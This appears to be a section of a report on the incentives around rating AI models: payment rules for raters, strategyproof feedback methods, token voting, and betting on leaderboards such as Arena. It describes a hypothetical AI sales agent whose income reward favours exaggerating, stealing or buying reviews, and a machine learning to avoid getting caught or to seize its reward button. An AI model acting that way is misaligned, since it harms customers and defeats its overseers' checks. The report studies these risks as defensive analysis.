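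Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if the other raters are careful and honest, each rater does best by being careful and honest too. They also prove that no other stable arrangement pays more. The proof assumes that each item really is either good or bad and that a careful rater does better than guessing. These assumptions fit checking for factual errors better than judging jokes. The bonus also shrinks when nearly every item deserves the same rating. The example's figures fit raters who are right 84% of the time. If 99% of the answers they judged were good, honest rating would earn less than 0.1 cents.

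The proof is also limited to raters who base their reports on their own judgement or on chance. If all the raters instead ask the same chatbot, and it also calls two thirds of answers good, they agree on every shared item and earn 10 × (1 − 0.556), or 4.4 cents, more than twice as much as honest raters. Many paid raters already use AI, so this may be a more practical threat than a secret agreement to say "good".

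### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Under these rules, someone with an unusual taste may have a reason to hide it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that is meant to remove that reason for opinions nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

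In the earlier example, 10% of raters punished an answer about a religious custom. If raters had predicted only 5% on average, punishing the answer would earn ln(10/5), or +0.69, while approving it would earn ln(90/95), or −0.05. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Raters in the minority therefore expect their opinion to be more common than the average prediction, which gives them a reason to report it.

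A thumbs button would need a second question to collect the predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh also point out that the guarantee depends on having a very large number of raters per item, which would be expensive if each were paid. They say a later version works with small groups but rewards raters most when they all blindly give the same answer.

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on people in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. They asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful. This is good evidence that such payments can reduce exaggeration, although the participants were not judging AI replies.

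It is less clear how well these methods would work in routine use. Lehmann (2024) reviews truth serums and peer prediction, calls for more tests with people, and notes that most of these methods are too complex to explain easily to participants. A rater who doesn't understand the payment rule, or doesn't believe honesty pays, may ignore the incentive.

### Bribes and vandals

Under the first rule, a rater who has seen a bad answer expects to earn 6 cents for saying so and 4 cents for praising it. Any bribe above 2 cents therefore makes praise the better choice. Someone could buy 200 false ratings for a little over $4, unless the raters also feared losing their accounts.

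Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays honest raters less but makes lying more expensive. In its simplest version, each report counts once towards agreement on its own item and once in a subtraction for another item. Praising a bad answer costs the rater 2 cents through the agreement and 3.3 cents through the subtraction, so a bribe would have to exceed 5.3 cents to make lying profitable.

Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all payments until they outweigh a rater's outside interests. To defeat a $50 bribe for one rating, the first rule would have to pay $250 for each match, and an honest rater would earn about $183 per rating. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the 10 cents in the formula would have to rise to about $94, and an honest rater would earn about $17 per rating. The company would have to pay these amounts for every rating that someone might want to buy.

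These figures assume that the peer is honest. Suppose some raters always praise one company's model, and the others know it. Under the first rule, once more than a sixth of raters do this, an honest rater who sees a bad answer from that model can earn more by praising it. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the threshold is 44% if the dishonest raters rate everything else honestly.

A vandal's enjoyment works like a bribe. If spoiling a rating is worth more than 5.3 cents to the vandal, neither rule pays enough at its original scale to deter them. A larger bonus might deter a vandal who also wants the money, but it has no effect on one who doesn't care about it, or on volunteer raters, who receive no bonus.

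### Raters who want a different model

Some raters lie because they want a model that suits them better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that raters will do this once they understand how their ratings are combined. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) shows that some existing methods lack this property. In an example adapted from the paper, Ann cares only about brevity and Bob only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both are honest, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to them in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system learns to give A. But Ann can pretend to dislike warmth as much as Bob likes it. Their reports on warmth then cancel out,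 leaving only brevity, so the system learns to give B. Ann's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad. Strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by rating dishonestly, also have a poor worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the greatest possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can leave everyone else dissatisfied, and choosing between two options fails if both are poor. The loss would be smaller among raters who mostly agree.

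Their own method gives better results but leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median for each quality. If Cal shares Bob's tastes, the values for warmth are 0, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. Ann can report −1 or −1,000 for warmth without changing that median. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

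The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons the rater has made, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The guaranteed limit on how much satisfaction honest raters lose has two parts. One shrinks as more people take part, but the other is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many raters, the developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons from each of them, which is unrealistic for chatbot users who press a button only occasionally.

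The guarantees also require each rater's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known qualities, as in Ann and Bob's case. The developer must be able to vary each quality independently, for example by adding warmth without making a reply longer. Raters must judge comparisons someone else has chosen, and these must cover the relevant behaviour well. The results are purely theoretical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes related proposals that borrow payment rules from auctions, but Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many settings.

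*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of method that are fully strategyproof if satisfaction is again a weighted sum. One takes a separate vote on each question the model will face. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating because each vote records only which reply they prefer. But strong feelings count no more than weak ones, so 9,000 people who slightly prefer an answer can outvote 1,000 people it insults.

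The other method, called random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters can't gain by lying, because a rater's report matters only if the system picks that rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each rater the same average satisfaction as this lottery, so a developer would not have to let one random draw decide the outcome.

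A comparison of several ways of combining preferences used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and whom to save from a runaway trolley. It showed how each method would distribute gains and losses. But it treated the recorded choices as honest, so it doesn't show whether real people would stop lying under a strategyproof method.

Such a method also can't stop a vandal who truly prefers a bad model, since that person can report the preference honestly. If 5 of 100 raters are vandals, random dictatorship gives them a 5% chance of deciding the outcome. If they open another 95 accounts, their chance rises to just over half.

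## What happens when the reward, or a bet on it, is real money?

The payment rules in the last section do little to stop someone who can make more money from a false rating than the developer pays for an honest one. Money can also affect a reward button when the developer charges for each press, when an AI system's reward is the money it earns, or when outsiders bet on the ratings.

### Charging for each press

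Suppose a press costs 5 cents. An honest user won't pay that if the slight improvement their press makes to the system is worth only 1 cent to them. An attacker who will gain $1,000 if the system recommends a certain product can buy 1,000 presses for $50, which is worthwhile if it raises their chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

The honest press may be worth far more than 5 cents to users as a whole. If 10,000 people each gain 1 cent from it, the total is $100, but the person who pays for it gets only 1 cent, while the attacker keeps the whole $1,000.

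A fee can make an attack easier if it deters honest users more than the attacker. Suppose honest users press the button 10,000 times on a subject when pressing is free, but only 100 times when each press costs 5 cents. If the attacker makes 1,000 false presses in both cases, the fee raises the attacker's share of presses from 9% to 91%. Without the fee, the system learns the true answer at 82% of the speed it would if all presses agreed. With the fee, it learns the false answer at that same 82%.

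The fee does discourage people who press for fun, since few would spend $50 on a joke. It also removes the advantage of fake accounts, because 1,000 presses cost the same from one account as from a thousand. But if tips go to the company that runs the system, the company can tip its own system and get the money back.

A deposit is a fee that honest raters normally get back. Suppose the system keeps the deposit whenever it judges a press to be false, which happens for 2% of honest presses and 60% of false ones.

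| Deposit | Average loss per honest press | Attacker's average loss on 1,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 0.8 cents | $240 |
| $2 | 4 cents | $1,200 |

With a deposit of 40 cents, the honest user still gains slightly from pressing, and the attack pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than 24 percentage points. A $2 deposit would defeat the attack entirely, but it would also deter the honest user.

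The system also needs a way to judge presses. If it compares each press with the majority view, it will take deposits from honest dissenters about as often as from vandals. The thousand people insulted by the answer about a religious custom would then lose their deposits for objecting.

### Votes weighted by tokens

Some blockchain projects give people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Someone who splits 1,000 tokens among 100 fake accounts gains no extra votes. Supporters usually argue that large holders will vote carefully, because bad decisions would reduce the value of their tokens.

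Steemit, a blogging site on a blockchain called Steem that launched in 2016, was a test of this argument. Users voted posts up or down, and the network paid authors and voters in new tokens. Many token holders rented out their votes through "bid bots", programs that voted for any post whose author paid them. In a 2019 study of Steemit, Chao Li and Balaji Palanisamy found that more than 16% of token transfers went to voters they suspected of being bots. Holders had much the same reason to sell their votes as with the 5-cent fee. A person with 1% of the tokens keeps all the rent from selling votes but bears only 1% of any resulting fall in the tokens' total value.

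In 2020, voters fought over control of Steem itself. Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit along with its large holding of Steem tokens. Steem's elected operators blocked the company from voting with those tokens. Several cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' tokens to help Sun replace the operators. Much of the community left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded the company's tokens. The usual argument for token voting is that voters have their own money at stake, which wasn't true of the exchanges when they voted with their customers' tokens.

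Bittensor is closer to a reward button. People called validators score the work of competing AI services, which earn tokens according to their scores. Validators backed by more tokens have more influence. If a score is higher than the level supported by validators with half the tokens, the network lowers it to that level. For example, if validators with 60% of the tokens give a service 0.2 and those with the other 40% give it 0.9, the network reduces the 0.9 to 0.2.

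This rule protects against people who hold a minority of the tokens, however many accounts they use, but not against those who hold a majority. It also rewards validators who agree with the others, and some have copied published scores instead of testing the services. Bittensor's developers responded with a way to hide scores temporarily. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun (2025) examined 64 of the network's separate markets and found that rewards depended overwhelmingly on the number of tokens held and were only weakly linked to quality.

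Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, combines deposits with token voting. Anyone who proposes or disputes the result of a bet must put up a deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote on the result. In March 2025, they decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not signed one. Traders accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own guidance but refused to give refunds. It is unclear whether that holder had bet on the result, but token voting does not prevent voters from doing so.

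### Income as the reward

In Byrnes's bank example, the operator gives a machine $100,000 to start with and promises to press the reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and use that time to look for crimes or other "funny business". The machine should ask in advance if it isn't sure what he would object to.

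Byrnes argues that the operator needs no special skill at supervising AI. Competent lawyers and accountants can do the basic checks, and a year gives the police and the public time to notice less obvious harm.

Income is harder to fake than a click because someone has to pay it. A vandal can approve a product a thousand times for nothing, but would need $10,000 to buy a $10 product a thousand times. A vandal who refuses to buy the product also doesn't reduce the income from other customers. Customers who spend their own money have some reason to find out whether the product works.

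This protection is weaker when the income depends on clicks. Streaming services pay royalties by play count, so people use bots to play songs and collect the royalties, as the bot-detection company Castle points out in an article on prediction markets. An AI system that earned royalties could also get paid for fake plays.

Real income can also reward bad behaviour. Suppose an AI sales agent describes a $10 product honestly and sells 100 a day, earning $1,000. If it exaggerates, it sells 150 and has to refund 20, so it earns $1,300. The training rule would reinforce the exaggeration, and customers who never noticed it would count as satisfied. Stealing $10 would raise the agent's bank balance as much as a sale does. The agent could also pay raters for favourable reviews. If each one costs $1 and brings in $3 of extra profit, the agent's reward rises by $2 per review.

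Even honestly earned income measures only what people with money will pay for. One customer who spends $1,000 counts as much as a hundred who spend $10 each, and people harmed by a product they didn't buy don't count.

The year of checks is meant to catch fraud and theft, and the operator can refuse to press the button if he finds any. But Byrnes warns that when rewards depend on what people observe, a machine may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. One commenter thought the promise in the bank example would have many loopholes once the machine was acting freely in the world. The commenter added that it would be a hopeful sign if a machine could seize the button and hadn't done so after a year. Byrnes agreed, but said he had in mind a machine that wasn't yet able to seize it.

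They disagreed more about how far the method extends beyond money. Byrnes can see whether $1 billion has arrived in his account, but he doubts he could judge a plan for controlling advanced AI, because experts have argued about such plans for years without settling the matter. The commenter thought that in many fields, including AI control, checking a solution is easier than finding one.

The long wait also makes the reward hard to learn from. Byrnes imagines a machine that can plan towards a press after receiving only a few. But under the training rules described at the start of this report, a single press after a year of work would give almost no indication of which actions had earned the money. Rewarding each day's income instead would give the machine more feedback, but the developer would have to give each reward before anyone had checked for fraud.

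### When it pays to fix a bet

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents suggests that traders think the event has about a 20% chance. When the event is a ranking or a count of clicks, a trader can buy contracts and then try to change the result. According to Castle, the attack makes sense if

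increase in the chance of winning × payout > cost of the attack, including the risk of detection.

For example, an attacker buys 100,000 contracts at 20 cents each for $20,000. If fake activity raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the contracts' expected value rises to $70,000. Even if the attack sometimes fails, it is profitable on average as long as faking the activity costs less than the $50,000 difference.

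The attacker may not be able to buy so many contracts at 20 cents, since large purchases push up the price. If the average price were 40 cents, only $30,000 would be left to cover the attack. Small markets therefore offer some protection. But an attacker can spread the cost of the fake accounts by using them for several bets.

Castle considers a bet most vulnerable when the stakes are large, the result is close, ordinary users generate the numbers, and the rules set an exact time for reading them. The fake activity then only has to last until that time. The company sells bot protection, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat, but its condition for profit is simple arithmetic.

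### The Spotify chart

In June 2026, Kalshi offered a bet on which artists would have a number one song on Spotify's US chart that month. Traders gave "Earrings", a 2024 song by Malcolm Todd, about a 2.5% chance, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*. The song's US streams rose by nearly 70% between Sunday 28 June and Monday 29 June, and it reached the top of the daily chart.

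Caleb Davies, a trader who follows music charts closely, publicly called the jump suspicious. He calculated that it had a 1 in 77 octillion chance of happening at random, assuming that daily changes follow a bell curve. That assumption is doubtful because songs can suddenly become popular for ordinary reasons. But Spotify's investigation also found bots. The company removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song fell to fourth place.

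Kalshi had already paid the winners by then, according to Bruce Gil's *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (2026). PYMNTS reports that people who had bet in the previous week won about 20 times their stake. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* puts the figure at roughly 30 times and describes the market as worth $3 million.

Suppose an attacker bought 100,000 contracts at 5 cents each, and the fake streams raised the chance of winning to 90%. The expected gain would be $85,000, or 17 cents for each of the 500,000 streams. A stream normally earns a fraction of a cent in royalties, so the attacker could afford to spend far more on each fake stream than someone committing ordinary royalty fraud.

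No one has proved that bettors were behind the streams. Spotify did not confirm a connection, and Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* (Bland, 2026) also describes the link as only an accusation. *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (CBS News, 2026) suggests a closer connection, stating that Spotify acted after discovering the suspicious bets, but the timing of a bet doesn't show who ran the bots. None of these reports suggests that Todd or his team was involved.

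When Davies complained, Kalshi's head of enforcement replied that only Spotify could confirm the use of bots. He also suggested that traders might have been copying bets on Polymarket. Davies pointed out that Polymarket's version of the bet didn't include Todd. Kalshi later said it was investigating, and Spotify asked both sites to remove its logo.

The case shows that this kind of fraud is difficult to investigate, because Spotify could not see who had placed the bets and Kalshi could not see the streams. False data can also be unrelated to a bet. When fake election polls spread in August 2026, people suspected an attempt to move prediction markets. The man who made them called them a "social experiment" and denied seeking a profit, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026).

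### Bets on the best AI model

Polymarket offers a bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The winner is the company with the highest-placed model on Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Kalshi has also offered bets on which AI model will top Arena's ranking. A bettor can influence the result by voting on Arena, without working for an AI company or having any opinion about its models.

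A bettor would first have to recognise the models behind the anonymous replies. Castle tried this by repeatedly asking Arena questions such as how to win on Polymarket. Google's model tended to begin its answers with "Winning", while Anthropic's used a different structure. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so a bettor can learn from every vote. This was a small, informal test, but the much larger studies described earlier found the same weakness.

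The Google-led team estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences and $99,000 with the strongest defence. If the attack raised the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, the bettor's contracts would have to pay more than $880 in the first case and $198,000 in the second for the attack to be profitable. Arena's real defences probably put the cost between these estimates, though new models and close rankings could make an attack cheaper.

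Bettors have a well-established incentive to rig Arena votes, but there is no documented case of anyone acting on it. Castle reports no actual attack by bettors, and the vote-rigging studies only simulated attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because when two models are nearly tied, a few hundred false votes could decide the bet, and the change would look much like the ranking's normal movement.

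False votes cast to win a bet could also affect training, because Arena gives developers some of its voting data. The bettor would not care about that effect and would probably never know about it. Looking for a motive among companies and campaigners would not help a developer filter out these votes, since the same bettor might favour Google's models one month and OpenAI's the next.

Prediction markets have caught people manipulating other bets. Kalshi found that George Santos, a former US congressman, had bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address and then tried to move the price by making misleading statements about his plans. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), he made $17,839.57. The exchange banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit. Leaving aside the ban, a penalty of that size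 makes cheating unprofitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%.

Kalshi's rules forbid trading by anyone with influence over the result, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence", as quoted in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*. Read literally, this would bar anyone who votes on Arena from betting on its ranking. Kalshi would struggle to enforce that, because it doesn't know who Arena's voters are. Santos was much easier to catch because he made his statements in public.

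Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that betting contracts on federally regulated exchanges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which Kalshi cited in its case against Santos. In the Spotify case, a former lawyer for the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Benzinga that the bots might have committed a federal crime. Some members of Congress want to go further with the BETS OFF Act, which would ban bets on events where "an individual knows or controls the outcome", although it isn't clear that this would cover a ranking that many people can influence but no single person controls.

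### Arena's own money

Arena is now a large business. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other companies detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million in June. Customers pay according to how much they use (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*), so income may not continue at the same rate.

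Investors expect the company to keep growing. It raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

When Arena announced the October investment, it said the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena also introduced a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. If bettors or customers came to care about this ranking too, people would have another reason to cheat.

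Arena has a good financial reason to stop false votes, because its customers pay for reliable information about what people prefer. But some of those customers are the companies it ranks, and a public scandal about rigged votes could threaten a business worth billions, so Arena may be keener to remove false votes than to talk about them. There is no evidence that it has hidden an attack. Arena also relies on unpaid volunteers for its votes, and in *$100M in eight months* it thanks them for "guiding AI towards your values". Its annualized revenue is about $1.20 for every vote it has ever collected.

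### Delays, limits and corrections

The simplest remedy is to wait before paying. If Kalshi had waited for Spotify to review the June chart, it would have known the streams were fake. Castle recommends delaying settlement while a fraud review is still possible, and pausing it if someone credibly reports fake activity. Honest winners would have to wait longer for their money, and an attack the review missed would still succeed.

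Delay alone would help less with Arena than with a daily music chart. Fake streams from Monday don't count towards Tuesday's chart, so an attacker has to keep buying more. Arena fits its scores to votes collected over a longer period, so a false vote counts until Arena removes it or new honest votes outweigh it. For the same reason, averaging the ranking over several days might not stop an attacker who had cast all the false votes beforehand.

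Markets can also limit the size of bets. If an attack again raises the chance of winning by 50 points and costs $10,000, it is unprofitable when the attacker's contracts can't pay more than $20,000. Traders can easily get around individual limits by using several accounts, so Castle suggests limiting the size of the whole market relative to the likely cost of an attack. The exchange would have to estimate that cost and account for bets on other sites, because someone could bet up to the limit on both Polymarket and Kalshi and pay for only one attack. A company that wanted first place for publicity might attack even if the bets were tiny.

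These limits conflict with the exchanges' interest in attracting trade. Kalshi's music contracts alone had passed $400 million in trading for 2026 by late April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity*. Exchanges also sometimes take bets on numbers that are easy to rig. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* describes bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated measure of online popularity. It was so easy to manipulate that its creators had to change their method twice before betting began.

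The rules of a bet should also specify what happens if Arena or Spotify later corrects its figures. For example, the bet could use the corrected ranking if the correction arrives within two weeks. Without such a rule, an exchange that has already paid must either accept the false result or try to recover money from winners, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

A correction rule would give Arena's fraud reviewers more power, since their decision could determine who wins a bet. Kalshi already forbids trading by people who work for the organisation that supplies the result. A bettor could also try to mislead the reviewers by casting obviously fake votes for a rival model, hoping the reviewers would also discard some of its genuine votes.

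An exchange could make small attacks less useful by refunding all bets when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically. Arena already publishes the uncertainty in its scores, so this rule would be easy to add. An attacker would then need enough false votes to create a clear lead, which would cost more and be easier to notice. Someone who expected to lose could still cast false votes to create a tie, but would recover only the stake.
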